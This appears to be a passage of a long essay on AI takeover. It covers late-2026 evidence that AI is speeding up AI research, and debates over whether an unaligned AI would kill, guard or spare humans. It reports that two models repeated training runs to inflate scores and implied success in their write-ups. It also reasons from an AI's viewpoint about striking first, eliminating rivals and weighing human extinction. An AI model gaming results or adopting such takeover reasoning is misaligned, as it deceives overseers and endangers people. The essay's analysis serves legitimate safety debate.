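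### The evidence on speed from late 2026

Developers now use AI for much of the work of building AI, but they disagree about how much it speeds them up. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It added that AI was automating some parts of the research but humans remained involved. On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

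These statements conflict less than they seem to. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains that "recursive self-improvement" here means AI helping scientists design, train, debug and improve its successors. AI had a large part in 91% of the lab's code changes in September, up from about 44% in April, but around 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. An AI can do much of the work while the people directing it still determine how fast it goes. The interview also came several weeks after the safety report, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

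In a test by Epoch AI, models struggled to match a recent human invention that they had never seen, a technique in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, the method from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Anthropic's Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that luck would raise their scores, and implied in their write-ups that they had succeeded. Newer models that had probably seen the human method during training still failed to match it fully.

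Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, though they call recent progress exceptionally fast. Their test covered only one invention, but the result fits Anthropic's findings. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code, but writing code that someone has asked for is much easier than deciding what is worth building. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* still describes a gap between present AI and a system that could design its own successor without help.

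The evidence of a speed-up at Anthropic is stronger. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks there reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and the estimate falls to 1.4 if METR includes models from all developers. METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration.

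In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that these figures mostly concern tasks with clear answers, so they may not apply to messier work. He also reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

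The result surprised even some people who follow the subject closely. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

Even that would give people more than milliseconds. At twice the old pace, a year's worth of progress takes six months. For it to take a millisecond, the pace would have to be about 30 billion times the old one. Suppose progress does run away, and each further year's worth doubles the pace again. The next year's worth takes six months, the one after that three months, then six weeks, then three weeks, and so on. The whole series fits into 12 months, and more progress happens in the last three weeks than in all the time before. But people could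 see it speeding up for most of that year.

That model is too simple, since an AI would run into shortages of chips, energy, cooling and robots long before the steps took milliseconds. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* listed obstacles like these and thought an AI, however intelligent, would find it nearly impossible to get around them all in hours or days. Another commenter expected a fairly fast takeoff but still thought AI would need slightly more than three years to go from doing 20% of AI research to doing all of it. They guessed that AI would then approach the physical limits of intelligence in about six months, but didn't take the six-month figure very seriously.

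For AI built roughly as it is today, then, months or years look much more likely than milliseconds. There is weaker evidence about what would happen once AI no longer needed people to direct its research, because nobody has observed an AI like that. It may also become harder to measure how close we are to such an AI. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI needs for this research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

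Leaders of the main Western laboratories don't claim to know how fast AI would improve either. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reprints a statement whose signatories include chief scientists and co-founders of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The signatories say it is hard to predict exactly how much automating AI research would accelerate progress, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace. If such tools worked, people would have more time to stop an AI.

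### Why a slow takeoff could be deadlier

Suppose people have a 1% chance each month of shutting down an AI while they still can. If they lose that ability after three days, the chance that they will have shut it down by then is about 0.1%. If they lose it after three years, the chance is about 30%.

A slow takeoff is therefore much more dangerous for the AI, which gives it more reason to strike first. But for much of the takeoff it couldn't kill everyone and survive, because without the people who run the power stations it would soon have no electricity. It could threaten people, or kill some of them, long before it could manage without any. This is roughly the situation in which Christiano expects weak AIs to kill a lot of people.

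The most dangerous time is when an AI no longer needs people but can't yet be sure of beating them. That period might last days in a fast takeoff or years in a slow one, and the AI might spend those years looking for an opportunity to get rid of its opponents.

A slow takeoff could therefore make an AI takeover less likely but deadlier if it happened. People would have more chances to prevent it, and the AIs that succeeded anyway would have spent longer at risk of being switched off. Someone who expects a slow takeoff could reasonably worry less about AI overall than someone who expects a fast one, yet think extinction more likely if AIs did take over.

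### The threat of a second superintelligence

People could still be a threat to an AI that they couldn't switch off. Soares argues that people who had just built one superintelligence could build another, and asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" This is a better argument than the one about the off switch, because it holds even if people couldn't defeat the AI themselves.

The threat from a rival AI would depend on how far behind it was. Suppose each AI doubles its industry every month. A rival that starts two months later will be a quarter of the size, but one that starts two years later will be about 17 million times smaller. The urgent threat would come from other laboratories that had almost finished building a superintelligence when the first one took over.

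Stopping those laboratories wouldn't require killing everyone. The laboratories need huge numbers of chips, which come from a few factories and sit in large data centres. An AI that controlled both would leave people with very little to build with. If killing everyone took longer than seizing the equipment, it would be a poor way to stop a rival AI that was only weeks from completion.

But controlling the equipment might not always be enough. If a mind like von Neumann's can run on 20 watts, someone who knew enough might eventually build a dangerous AI with far less equipment than a data centre. The first AI would then have to monitor people as well as data centres.

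However, killing people wouldn't remove every possible rival. If several AIs survived the takeover, each would have much more to fear from the others than from people, and killing people would remove only the danger they added. That danger would also shrink as the AI spread through space, because a rival that started on Earth a thousand years later could never overtake spacecraft that had already left at nearly the speed of light.

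### Ignoring, guarding or killing people

Soares compares the danger of leaving people alone with the difficulty of guarding them and the difficulty of killing them. We can compare these options by how much the AI would lose on average under each, as a share of everything it hopes to get. This loss includes the resources it would use and the chance that things would go wrong. We assume for now that the AI has no other reason to prefer people alive or dead.

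Shulman's idea of several superintelligent police for every human allows a rough estimate of the power needed to guard humanity. If each ran on 20 watts, five per person would use 800 gigawatts for eight billion people, as much as the people's own bodies. That is several per cent of civilisation's current power use, a serious burden for an AI in the middle of a fight. But an AI with all the Sun's energy could run 2,500 such guards per person on a trillionth of it. Guards with robot bodies would need more power, but the AI could supply that too.

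The table applies this to a weak AI and a dominant one, using invented numbers. The weak AI can run its own power stations but will need three years to become safe from people. If it ignores them, they have a 20% chance of stopping it in that time. If it guards them, there is an 8% chance that the guards fail and a 2% chance that it loses to a rival because it diverted so much power. If it tries to kill everyone, there is a 5% chance that the attempt goes badly enough for it to lose everything.

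For the dominant AI, the figures for guarding come from Christiano, who suggests that it would take less than a trillionth of the AI's resources to keep the chance of serious inconvenience from humans below one in a billion. The table uses the upper end of both figures and treats "serious inconvenience" as losing everything, which makes guarding look worse than he suggests. The figures for ignoring people and for killing them are invented. They assume that ignored people would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of eventually building an AI that took everything, and that killing them would use a trillionth of the AI's resources and leave no danger.

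| What the AI expects to lose | Weak AI | Dominant AI |
|---|---|---|
| If it ignores people | 20% | 1 part in 10,000 |
| If it guards them | 10% | about 1 part in a billion |
| If it kills them | 5% | 1 part in a trillion |
| Gain from killing instead of guarding | 5% | about 1 part in a billion |

As Soares says, both the dominant AI and the weak one lose least by killing everyone, but the weak AI gains 50 million times as much from doing so. An AI willing to give up a millionth of its resources to keep people alive would guard them if it was dominant, because guarding them would take only a billionth of its resources. If it was weak, it would kill them, because sparing them would lose it 50,000 times what it was willing to give up.

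The weak AI's choice also depends on the numbers. If an attack had a 30% chance of failing, the AI would do better to guard people, or even to ignore them. If it still needed human workers, it would lose almost everything by killing them.

The AI's choice also depends on takeoff speed. A 20% chance of trouble over three years, spread evenly, is only about 0.6% in the first month. If the AI expected to become dominant within a month, ignoring people until then would be less risky than an attack with a 5% chance of failure. An AI in a fast takeoff might therefore wait until it could kill people without risk to itself, and by then it could also guard them safely.

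### Is killing really simpler?

Soares's argument that an AI would kill humans rather than guard them is strongest over long periods, because guards would have to succeed every year, whereas the AI would have to kill everyone only once. Guards with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing each year would almost certainly fail at some point in the roughly five billion years the Sun has left. Christiano's figure is reassuring only if it covers the AI's whole future, not just one year.

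But a failure in the distant future would do less harm, because by then the AI would have spread far beyond the people it was guarding. It could also keep improving its guards while preventing people from improving their technology. And killing is simple only if the AI can be sure that nobody has survived.

Killing people would also be irreversible, so an AI that wasn't sure whether they might be useful could keep them under guard and decide later. This would be a good reason for a dominant AI to wait, but a weaker AI might not be able to risk it.

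Instead of giving everyone a guard, the AI could destroy the chip factories and laboratories and then check occasionally that nobody was rebuilding them. This would take far fewer guards, but if the AI also destroyed the industry that people use to grow and transport food, billions could starve. The survivors would be no threat for a long time, so the AI could remove most of the danger without causing extinction.

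### Whether the AI would have to be afraid

RomanS says that an AI that kept killing people after they became harmless would have to be stupid or afraid. That would be true if people posed no danger at all. But an AI could correctly put the danger at one in a billion and still kill everyone, if it expected to lose less by killing them than by living with that risk and had no other reason to spare them. People on quiet streets lock their doors without being frightened, because it takes only a second.

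The comparison with the sloth leaves out that soldiers don't want to kill a sloth and that other people would be appalled if they did. An indifferent AI would have neither reason to hold back, so people would be safe from it only if they posed too little danger to be worth the effort of killing.

In the table, that would mean a danger below one in a trillion. It is hard to believe that people who had just built a superintelligence would pose so little danger if the AI ignored them. The danger might be that low if the AI guarded them, since Christiano says only that it would be well below one in a billion. But the AI would also have to count the resources it used for guarding. For a dominant AI that cares nothing for people, the answer depends on tiny numbers that nobody can estimate, and even a very weak reason to spare people would outweigh them.

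## Whether an AI would care about humans a little, and whether that would be enough

If sparing everyone takes so little of a dominant AI's resources, whether people survive depends almost entirely on whether the AI wants them to live even slightly. Christiano thinks the chance that it does could be about 50% or even somewhat lower, but not close to zero. As Christiano understands him, Yudkowsky puts the chance close to zero for an AI built with machine learning. This disagreement changes the probability of extinction more than any other in the dispute.

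### Why an AI might care a little

In an online exchange with Soares, Christiano called an AI kind if it would spend some of its resources helping weak creatures that already exist to get what they want. An AI that merely liked the look of cows wouldn't qualify, because it might prefer something cow-shaped that it had made itself. He had in mind an AI that would make a trivial effort for people, not big sacrifices.

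Humans are the only very intelligent minds anyone has observed, and Christiano thinks they would give well over a millionth of their resources to protecting the wishes of weak creatures. On that estimate, anyone confident that an AI would give less than a trillionth must expect it to be less than a millionth as kind as humans. A single example is weak evidence, but Christiano thinks it is better than guessing which kinds of mind are common. Evolution puts almost no pressure on an animal to lose such a small preference, and he sees no reason why training would put more on an AI.

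The hundred drives that Yudkowsky imagines an AI having would also improve people's chances of surviving. If each drive independently had a 2% chance of including some wish for people to live, the chance that at least one did would be 87%.

AIs also learn from human writing. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic, contrasts this with natural selection, which couldn't make early humans want to spread their genes as such because they had no concept of genes. Early in training, a language model learns what honesty and helpfulness are, so later training can build its motives from those concepts. Carlsmith accepts that an AI could understand a concept without being motivated by it, and still finds it quite plausible that AIs will have very strange motives.

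The online essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* compares the concern an AI would need to spare humanity with the concern people might have for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Humans probably wouldn't let the octopuses die out if saving them was safe and took hardly any effort. Training on human writing might give an AI about that much concern for people.

Yudkowsky argues that humans are kind because of accidents in their history. They needed to trade favours, they usually lived among allies, and they understood each other by imagining themselves in the other's place. Christiano counts about ten such accidents in Yudkowsky's explanation and thinks they support the opposite conclusion. If ten different things made humans kinder, kindness has many possible causes, and an AI might have some of its own, such as training that rewards it for treating people well. He finds more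 compelling the pessimists' argument that evolution mostly shaped humans before they were very clever, whereas developers will keep training AIs as the AIs become cleverer. That training could remove an AI's kindness, but only if being kind made it do worse in training.

Learning from people might not make an AI kind to them. One commenter pointed out that people are often kind only to their own group, and that humanity produced both Gandhi and Hitler. Another observed that people devote far more resources to eating animals than to protecting them.

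### Kindness is not a single scale

In the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares object to imagining alignment as a scale from 0 to 100%. They argue that an AI could act nicely 95% of the time for many reasons that would stop applying once it had far more options, so it would not necessarily have 95% of a nice person's willingness to share.

They also distinguish between having some human values and having all of them but giving each little weight. An AI with something like curiosity and a conservationist's love of nature might seem humane to people and still change humanity to suit itself, as Soares warned Christiano.

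Soares doubts that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if he could instead spend it helping them develop into creatures that understood friendship. He expects an AI to have its own ideas about how people should develop, and those ideas might not include anything as pleasant as friendship.

### The fragility of value

This reply resembles Yudkowsky's older argument, in *Value is Fragile* (2009), that the future would contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals shaping it inherited human values in detail. He thinks losing even one value can be enough to cause this. *In Praise of Boredom* puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of his list of such values. An AI that had every human value except a desire for novelty might work out the best possible day and repeat it forever.

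*Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) defines fragility more generally as the claim that slightly different values tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. *An even deeper atheism* (Carlsmith, 2024) reconstructs the reasoning as follows. Suppose an AI's goal is close to the right one. In familiar situations, pursuing either goal mostly means doing the same things. But a superintelligence can choose from a far larger range of possible worlds, and it will choose whichever one scores highest on its own goal. If the two goals are no longer correlated at such extremes, that world will be no better by the standard of the right goal than one picked at random, and almost every random arrangement of matter is worthless.

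Carlsmith uses pictures of cats to illustrate the difference that optimisation makes. A program whose model of cats is slightly wrong can still recognise most cats in unfamiliar photographs. The errors matter much more if the program has to produce the most catlike image possible, because an image may score highest as a result of those errors.

He says that nobody has worked the argument out rigorously. The researcher Katja Grace has also observed that Yudkowsky's examples are rather particular kinds of small difference. One of them removes boredom entirely, which is not like having slightly less of it.

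The argument also seems to apply to humans. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. They agree about most everyday choices, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might empty it of life. If every small difference in values were disastrous, most people with that much power would be nearly as dangerous to others as an AI would be. Carlsmith thinks many humans would do far better than that.

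One reason a little care might be enough is that some values include concern for how things go by other people's standards. An AI with that concern wouldn't need to know exactly what makes a human life good, because it could let people decide. This is an exception to the fragility of value, the idea that getting values slightly wrong can ruin the outcome. But Carlsmith has some sympathy for the worry that the right kind of concern is itself a narrow target.

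Yudkowsky says the book does not rely heavily on fragility, because he doesn't expect developers to come close enough for a near miss. He expects parts of an AI's goal to look roughly right in training and then lead to very different outcomes.

### A bad future is not the same as extinction

People in this debate often conflate whether an AI cares about people, whether its caring keeps the people now living alive, and whether the result is good. The fragility argument is mainly about the last question.

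*Being nicer than Clippy* (Carlsmith, 2024) separates the danger that AIs will kill everyone from the danger that they will fill the future with worthless things. A utilitarian with unlimited power might take everyone's bodies apart to build the most efficient source of pleasure. The future would be wonderful by the utilitarian's standards, but everyone would be dead. Carlsmith also imagines a group of kind, law-abiding humans who want to spend all their own money on paperclips. If they came to own nearly the whole universe, most of it would be wasted, but they wouldn't have killed anyone to get it.

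Yudkowsky and Soares give seven examples of how an AI might do something like caring about people a little, to argue that very few kinds of caring lead to a wonderful future. The table applies a different test to these examples.

| What the AI does | Would people now living survive? |
|---|---|
| Grants every wish, until someone wishes for humanity's destruction | No |
| Keeps people apart and grants limited wishes, which most people use to ruin their minds or lives | At least some would |
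| Builds them a small world that satisfies their cruel desires as well as their kind ones | Yes |
| Governs them by the values of the 2020s, however much they come to dislike it | Yes |
| Lets them develop, but steers them towards what it prefers | Yes, though they might change beyond recognition |
| Treats all animals as nearly equal and builds a paradise for nematode worms | Unclear |
| Scans their brains and leaves the copies to themselves | Only if a copy counts as the same person |

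Only one of the seven examples clearly ends with everyone dead. They are illustrations, not predictions, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that reality would either never start down this path or take a much weirder one. But the list supports the claim that the future would be bad much better than the claim that everyone would die. Yudkowsky and Soares also think an AI is unlikely to keep some happy humans in a terrarium, but extinction is a stronger claim, since it requires that no unhappy humans survive either.

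Even if caring about humans in the right way is a narrow target, the argument for extinction also requires that most other kinds of caring leave nobody alive. Soares made roughly that claim to Christiano. He guessed that there are so many ways to care about weaker creatures that an AI would probably kill people rather than keep them alive in a warped form. But he wasn't sure he would go above 90% on this, and he said the conversation had moved him somewhat towards thinking that an AI would keep people and warp them. Suppose half of all AIs that take over care in some way, and 90% of those still kill everyone, as do all the AIs that don't care. The chance that someone survives is then 5%, which is too high for anyone to be 99% sure of extinction.

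Christiano thinks that an AI could avoid killing people much more easily than it could give them a good future. An AI that gave any weight to what people wanted could ask them, and they would say that they didn't want to die. If people hated the kind of help it was offering, it could try another kind. Soares replied that he worried less about help people would hate than about people agreeing to one change after another and ending up somewhere they would have rejected at the start, like teenagers who could permanently commit themselves to a foolish philosophy. That is a serious danger, but it assumes that the AI keeps people alive long enough to agree to the changes.

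An AI could also care about humanity without caring about anyone in particular. A comment on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes an AI that lets everyone die and later restarts humanity from genetic data and internet archives. This would preserve something the AI's makers valued but do nothing for the people who had died.

### From caring slightly to spending slightly

An AI that wanted the people now living to survive might still spend nothing on them. A commenter who disagreed with Greenblatt gave the example of a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. If the two fruits cost the same, the shopper will buy only peaches rather than put 1% of their grocery money into apples, unless they like some variety.

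Whether an AI behaves like this depends on the form of its preferences. Let *x* be the share of its resources that it spends on its main goal and *y* the share it spends on people, so that *x* + *y* = 1. Each AI in the table gives people a weight of one millionth.

| What the AI maximises | Share it spends on people |
|---|---|
| *x* + 0.000001*y* | Nothing |
| 0.999999 log *x* + 0.000001 log *y* | One millionth |
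| *x*, plus 0.000001 if everyone lives | Just enough to keep everyone alive, if that is less than a millionth |

The AI in the top row gains a million times as much from any resource by spending it on its main goal, so it spends nothing on people. For the AI in the middle row, each doubling of the resources spent on a goal adds the same value, which makes the first small share spent on any goal extremely valuable. It therefore divides its resources in proportion to the weights. The AI in the bottom row treats human survival as all or nothing. If keeping everyone alive takes a billionth of its resources, it gains a thousand times as much as it gives up.

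Greenblatt replied that caring slightly meant being willing to give up perhaps a billionth or a trillionth of everything, however rich the AI became. He finds this natural because humans are often like that. Even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The commenter agreed that some humans care this way, but thought it a poor description of an AI trained with reinforcement learning.

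The difference matters because the resources an AI expects to have could grow enormously. Suppose an AI values human survival as much as what it could make from 1,000 stars. If it expected to have only one star, it would give up that star to save people. But if it could reach 10²¹ stars, Ord's lower figure, giving up a billionth of its resources to save people would mean giving up a trillion stars, a billion times what human survival was worth to it.

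An AI might also spare people because it has a rule against killing and never weighs their lives against galaxies. Carlsmith compares this to an honest person who discards any option that involves lying and then chooses among the rest. He suspects that small mistakes in such a rule are less dangerous than small mistakes in a goal, for the same reason that recognising cats is easier than producing the most catlike image.

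But an AI that has taken over has already broken or evaded any rules its makers gave it against seizing power. Carlsmith warns that an AI may avoid the exact act a rule forbids but do something almost equivalent. A rule against killing people might not stop it from running factories that make the Earth too hot for people to survive.

### When another weak wish gets in the way

A wish that people should live can easily outweigh what the AI would give up by sparing them and still lose to another weak wish about the same people. To see how, measure everything in billionths of what the AI could get from its main goal, and suppose that:

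- sparing people takes 1;
- the AI's wish for them to live unaltered is worth 1,000;
- it also has a wish for agreeable humans, worth 1,500;
- building agreeable imitations of people takes 1.

All these numbers are invented. The AI's best choice depends on whether it wants agreeable humans to exist somewhere or wants the people alive now to become agreeable.

| What the AI does | Value if it wants agreeable humans somewhere | Value if it wants present people to be agreeable |
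|---|---|---|
| Kills everyone | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves people as they are | 999 | 999 |
| Alters people to make them agreeable | 1,499 | 1,499 |
| Kills everyone and builds imitations | 1,499 | −1 |
| Leaves people as they are and builds imitations elsewhere | 2,498 | 998 |

An AI that cares a little about living people might also want agreeable humans to exist. It could satisfy both wishes by leaving people as they are and building agreeable imitations on another planet. The wishes conflict only if it wants the people now living to be agreeable, and then its best option is to alter them. Some alterations might amount to killing the person, but many would not.

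The AI would not necessarily build a second batch of imitations instead of sparing the originals. If every batch were worth 1,500 times the resources it took to make, the AI would fill the universe with them, and its wish for agreeable humans would be its main goal. A wish that is weak overall but strong enough to be worth acting on must eventually be satisfied, and the AI can then turn to its next wish.

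Soares's expectation that an AI would replace people with improved imitations therefore holds only if the AI doesn't separately want the originals to live. That could well be true. An AI that learned to value human conversation might not value the particular humans alive when it took over. Christiano is describing an AI that cares about those particular humans, which is why he and Soares reach such different conclusions from an equally weak preference.

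### Wishes that favour harming people

An AI with many drives is also more likely to have one that favours harming people. If each of the 100 drives in the earlier example had a 2% chance of including a wish for people to die, the chance of at least one such wish would be 87% too. If the AI gave a weight of 1,000 to its wish for people to live and 1,200 to its wish for them to die, it would kill everyone.

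Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about concepts an AI picks up from its training text. They write that the AI would care roughly as much about Hell as about Heaven unless it were biased towards the things people speak of fondly. Human writing is full of revenge and cruelty as well as kindness.

But there probably is such a bias. Most people who write about human extinction treat it as terrible, and developers train AIs to help people and to refuse to harm them. This training may fail to make an AI care about people, but it is hard to see why it would make an AI as likely to want them dead as to want them alive.

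Training might more plausibly give an AI a distorted wish about people. An AI rewarded for pleasing its users might want permanently pleased humans, and might do something to people that amounted to killing them. Greenblatt estimates that, after a takeover, there is about a 4% chance of extinction from active wishes to harm people and about an 8% chance that such wishes would kill a large number of people. He thinks an AI that reflected on a distorted wish would probably come to want something less specific, with no special interest in the people now living. A friendly wish might also become less specific on reflection, until it no longer protected anyone in particular.

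People treat farm animals badly mainly because they get something from the animals. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that an advanced AI would have no such reason to mistreat people, because it would have no use for them. This makes exploitation less likely, but an AI could still mistreat people out of spite.

An AI might also have slight wishes about the Earth, such as making it beautiful or saving its ecosystems. The commenter who raised the example of peaches asked why an AI that acted on a slight wish to keep people alive wouldn't also act on these, even if doing so killed everyone. Greenblatt answered that the AI could keep people alive while doing something else with the planet. People might have to live in shelters, but the two wishes would conflict only if the AI could not, or would not, move people out of the way.

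### Whether the caring would last

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubts that an AI would still care about existing people after thinking about it much harder. He compares this with how people's attitudes to gods have changed. Someone in an earlier age might have been shocked that future humans would do nothing for the gods, but those humans had stopped believing in the gods rather than become callous. An AI might similarly decide that "what humans want" was a confused idea, or that creating better beings would be kinder than favouring those who already existed.

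Greenblatt finds it implausible that humans would end up like this. He thinks most people, however long they reflected, would still want to preserve anyone who wished to go on living. If he is right, reflection doesn't always destroy such concern, though an AI might start with a weaker or stranger version of it. Habryka himself expects the results of reflection to be chaotic and to differ between minds. This is a reason to doubt that concern for people would last, but also to be less than nearly certain that it would disappear.

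Competition could remove an AI's concern for people even if the AI never reflected on its values. One commenter imagined AIs building successors over many generations, until those best at seizing resources became the most common. Tiny amounts of caring might not survive this. Greenblatt replied that an AI that cared slightly about people could do whatever was necessary to stay powerful and act on its caring later, so it need not lose to an AI that didn't care at all. This works for most wishes, such as building something beautiful, because they can wait a million years. But people need air and food in the meantime, so an AI that cared about them would have to provide these while the competition was still going on.

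## Whether anyone else would pay the AI to spare humans

An AI that cared nothing for people could still have a reason to keep them alive if somebody else cared about them and would reward it for doing so. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, on their book's website. They write that a superintelligence wouldn't leave people the 800 gigawatts they live on unless it cared enough about "that outcome or its consequences", and a reward would be one such consequence.

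After a takeover, the AI could take anything that people on Earth had to offer, so anyone paying it to spare humans would have to be out of its reach.

### Selling humanity to aliens

The AI might one day meet an alien civilisation strong enough to defend its own territory. Some of the aliens might want humans to exist, out of kindness or curiosity, and offer matter or energy in exchange for them. The AI would spare people for this reason only if it believed that it had a good enough chance of meeting such aliens, and that they would offer more than it had used to keep humans available.

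A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* asked why aliens would be more likely than the AI to want humans in a zoo, then suggested that there may be many alien civilisations, so it doesn't matter if the average one has no interest. A reader of the Redwood Research notes was more doubtful, arguing that general kindness wouldn't be enough. The aliens would have to mind the loss of humans so much that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for it.

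The sale would also be far in the future. The fullest case for payment is David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). It puts the nearest expanding aliens at least 100 million light years away, because if they were more common, they would already have conquered Earth. Even if both sides spread at nearly the speed of light, they wouldn't meet for about 50 million years. Keeping a human population alive that long is a lot of trouble for a possible sale. The AI could instead store a record of everyone's brain, which needs no food or air, and put a copy on every spacecraft it launched.

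In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an unaligned AI that sells its record of Earth to distant aliens, who run digital humans for their own purposes. Those humans could debate whether everyone had technically died. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the most plausible story they know in which humanity goes on living after such an AI, but they don't consider it a happy one.

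### A world that might be a test

Matolcsi proposes that the reward would come instead from humans, or beings like them, in a world where alignment succeeded. They would use a small part of their resources to simulate many societies about to build AGI. When an unaligned AI took over a simulated world, they would watch what it did.

To pass, the AI would have to prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival, leave people otherwise unharmed, and alter its own code so that it would let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. The simulators would then reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it failed, it could expect at most a computer to run on.

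An AI that takes over the real world can't be sure that it isn't in one of these tests. Matolcsi wants it to commit to sparing humans before it becomes clever enough to find out, and an AI that investigated first would fail the test. Once committed, it would leave people alone even if it later conquered the rest of the universe and became confident that everything was real.

The AI doesn't have to think a test is likely. Suppose that sparing humans takes a billionth of its resources, and let *p* be the chance that it is in a test and *r* the reward for passing. If the world is a test, it gains *r* by sparing people. If the world is real, it loses a billionth. Sparing them is worthwhile when

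*p* × *r* > (1 − *p*) × one billionth.

| Reward, as a share of what a real AI would control | Smallest chance of a test that makes sparing people worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 10 billionths | 1 in 11 |
| A millionth | about 1 in 1,000 |
| A thousandth | about 1 in a million |

Matolcsi's offer of ten planets for one corresponds to the top row. He would run enough simulations that an AI in this position would more likely than not be in one.

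The calculation changes if the AI would lose much by sparing people. If a rival was so close behind that sparing them would lower the AI's share of the universe by 1%, a reward of a millionth would be enough only if the AI was more than 99.99% sure it was being tested. Matolcsi accepts this, and thinks an AI in a hurry might use weapons of mass destruction if they improved its chance of taking over first, whatever anyone had promised it.

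The AI must also have some idea of what the simulators want. Soares objects that they might just as easily reward it for pursuing its own goals efficiently, or for making corkscrews. Each chance in the table should therefore be the chance of a test that rewards sparing people minus the chance of an equally generous one that rewards killing them. The essay *Our Reality* suggests that the simulator is more likely to be a paperclip maker, which would have thousands of galaxies' worth of resources and would want to learn what kinds of AI it might meet. But a simulator that only wanted information would have no reason to reward killing people. The possibility of such a simulator lowers the chance of a test that rewards sparing people, but it gives the AI no reason to kill them, and a large enough reward would make sparing them worthwhile even if the test were unlikely.

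Matolcsi thinks the descendants of humans would have at least as much reason as anyone to simulate Earth at this point in history. He published the proposal partly so that a future AI would read it and conclude that people intend to run such tests. Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2021) addresses the AI directly and lists practical reasons why exterminating humanity isn't in its interest.

### Trade without contact

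*Acausal trade* is an exchange between parties who can never communicate, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other will do. Suppose a paperclip-making AI rules one world and humans rule another, and nothing can pass between them. The humans make some paperclips in their world if they predict that the AI spares the people in its world, and none otherwise. An AI that knows this can get more paperclips made overall by sparing people.

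The other world could be a distant part of an infinite universe or, if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, another branch of history where events went differently. The AI must believe that such places exist and that somebody there can predict its choice. It must also value paperclips that it will never see or use, because an AI that cares only about what happens within its reach has nothing to gain.

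This kind of deal doesn't require simulations. *Acausal normalcy* points out that two parties can reach an agreement with much less computing by using arguments or formal proofs about each other. Matolcsi agrees that an ideally rational AI might accept the deal even if it had no doubt about whether it was in a simulation. He would still run simulations, in case the AI that takes over is less comfortable with abstract reasoning and takes the possibility of a test more seriously.

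The AI also has to predict what distant civilisations would do. Greenblatt notes in the comments on Matolcsi's post that it may not yet be good at this during a takeover and just after it, when sparing people requires it to give up the most.

### Whether enough worlds survive

Soares's main argument against all this comes from an earlier post on decision theory, which Matolcsi was answering. Soares argues that an AI would cooperate only if somebody gave it more than it gave up, not because it likes cooperating. He was mostly addressing people who hoped it would hand over galaxies, or even half the universe, whereas Matolcsi asks for one planet and offers ten in return.

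But sparing even one planet may take too much of humans' resources if they keep control in very few worlds. Suppose again that sparing people takes a billionth of an AI's resources. If humans kept control in a fifth of all worlds, they could more than make up for the AIs' loss in the rest with just over four billionths of what they owned. They would need a thousandth if they kept control in one world in a million, and everything they owned if they kept control in one in a billion.

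Soares thinks that if an AI kills everyone, the human survivors in other branches could be far rarer than one in a billion, which is about the chance of winning 30 coin tosses in a row. He gives the example of a world 75 lucky quantum coin tosses away from success. Even by offering all the matter they had, its surviving branches could hardly get the others a single star. This is compatible with putting humanity's chances at 20%, since people who do so may mean they are 20% sure that alignment is easy enough for nearly every branch to succeed, not that a fifth of the branches will. In that case, a takeover would be evidence that humans had failed in almost every branch.

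Greenblatt and Matolcsi reply that this is hard to reconcile with Soares's career. Quantum chance helps determine which children are born. If Soares's work lowers the risk of takeover by even one part in ten billion, a single chance event before his birth could have changed the risk by that much, far more than 75 coin tosses would allow. I think this is a good argument against Soares's number, but one surviving branch in ten billion would still be too few to compensate the AI for a billionth. Greenblatt concedes that these would be poor odds for a trade.

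The odds might be better in branches that split from ours earlier. Soares agrees that 75 lucky events 50 years ago would very likely have been enough, because they could have changed who was born. But survivors in those branches would be more distantly related to us and have far more doomed worlds to consider, so they may not care especially about ours.

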